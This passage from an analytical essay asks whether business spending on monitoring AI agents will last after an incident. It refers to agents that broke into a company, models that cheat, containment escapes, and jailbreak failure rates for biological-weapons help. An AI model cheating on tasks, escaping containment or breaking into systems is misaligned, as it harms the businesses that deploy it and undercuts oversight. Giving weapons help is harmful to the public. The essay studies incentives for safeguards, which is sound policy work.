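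Letting small incidents happen so that governments take notice is risky. The incidents affect parties that never agreed to the strategy, such as Hugging Face, and governments may respond with the wrong rules or none. A developer that saved its best monitors until models became truly dangerous would also have to recognise the danger early enough, then rely on monitors it had hardly used. Proponents of the thermostat argument acknowledge that the timing is very uncertain.

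The argument is most worrying for risks that give little or no warning. Businesses have some reason to demand better control of AI agents now that they have seen agents break into a company, but they have not seen a chatbot's advice lead to a pandemic. If they wait for such an incident before caring about biological weapons, the first one could be the catastrophe.

### How to tell a lasting change from a brief reaction

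A rise in spending since July would not by itself show that the incident had permanently changed demand. Funding announcements for agent-monitoring companies began in June, before the incident, and insurers' exclusions had already given businesses another reason to buy protection. Companies are also using more agents. If a bank doubles its spending on agents from $10 million to $20 million and its spending on monitoring them from $500,000 to $1 million, monitoring still equals 5% of what it spends on agents.

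If the thermostat argument is right, spending will fall after a quiet period, but there has hardly been one yet. Developers were still disclosing incidents in September, so high spending in autumn 2026 would fit either a lasting change or a brief reaction. The following data, collected over a year or more without a major incident, would help to tell which it is.

| Data | Sign of a brief reaction | Sign of a lasting change |
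|---|---|---|
| Spending on monitoring and security, as a share of spending on AI | Falls back to its level before July | Stays higher |
| Customers' contracts with developers | Customers ask about containment once, then renew on the old terms | Renewed contracts require outside tests and prompt notice of escapes |
| Developers' internal controls | Developers relax them after fixing the known flaws | Developers keep them even when they slow research |
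| Choice of model | Buyers go back to comparing price and ability | Buyers pay more for models that cheat less |

Even if demand for safeguards lasts, it could be limited to those that prevent buyers' own losses. Gray Swan also measures how often models' safeguards fail when someone tries to get help with biological weapons. In a single attempt, the failure rate is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. A bank that chooses Gemini 4 Neon loses almost nothing from its weaker weapons safeguards, although it does lose money when its agent cheats.

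Researchers could test whether buyers care about weapons safeguards by comparing sales of models that differ in those safeguards but have similar prices, abilities and cheating rates. If the models with stronger safeguards sold better, customers would be paying to protect strangers. If only cheating rates affected sales, customers would still be paying to protect themselves, and loss of control would get more attention than biological weapons because it can hurt the buyer first.
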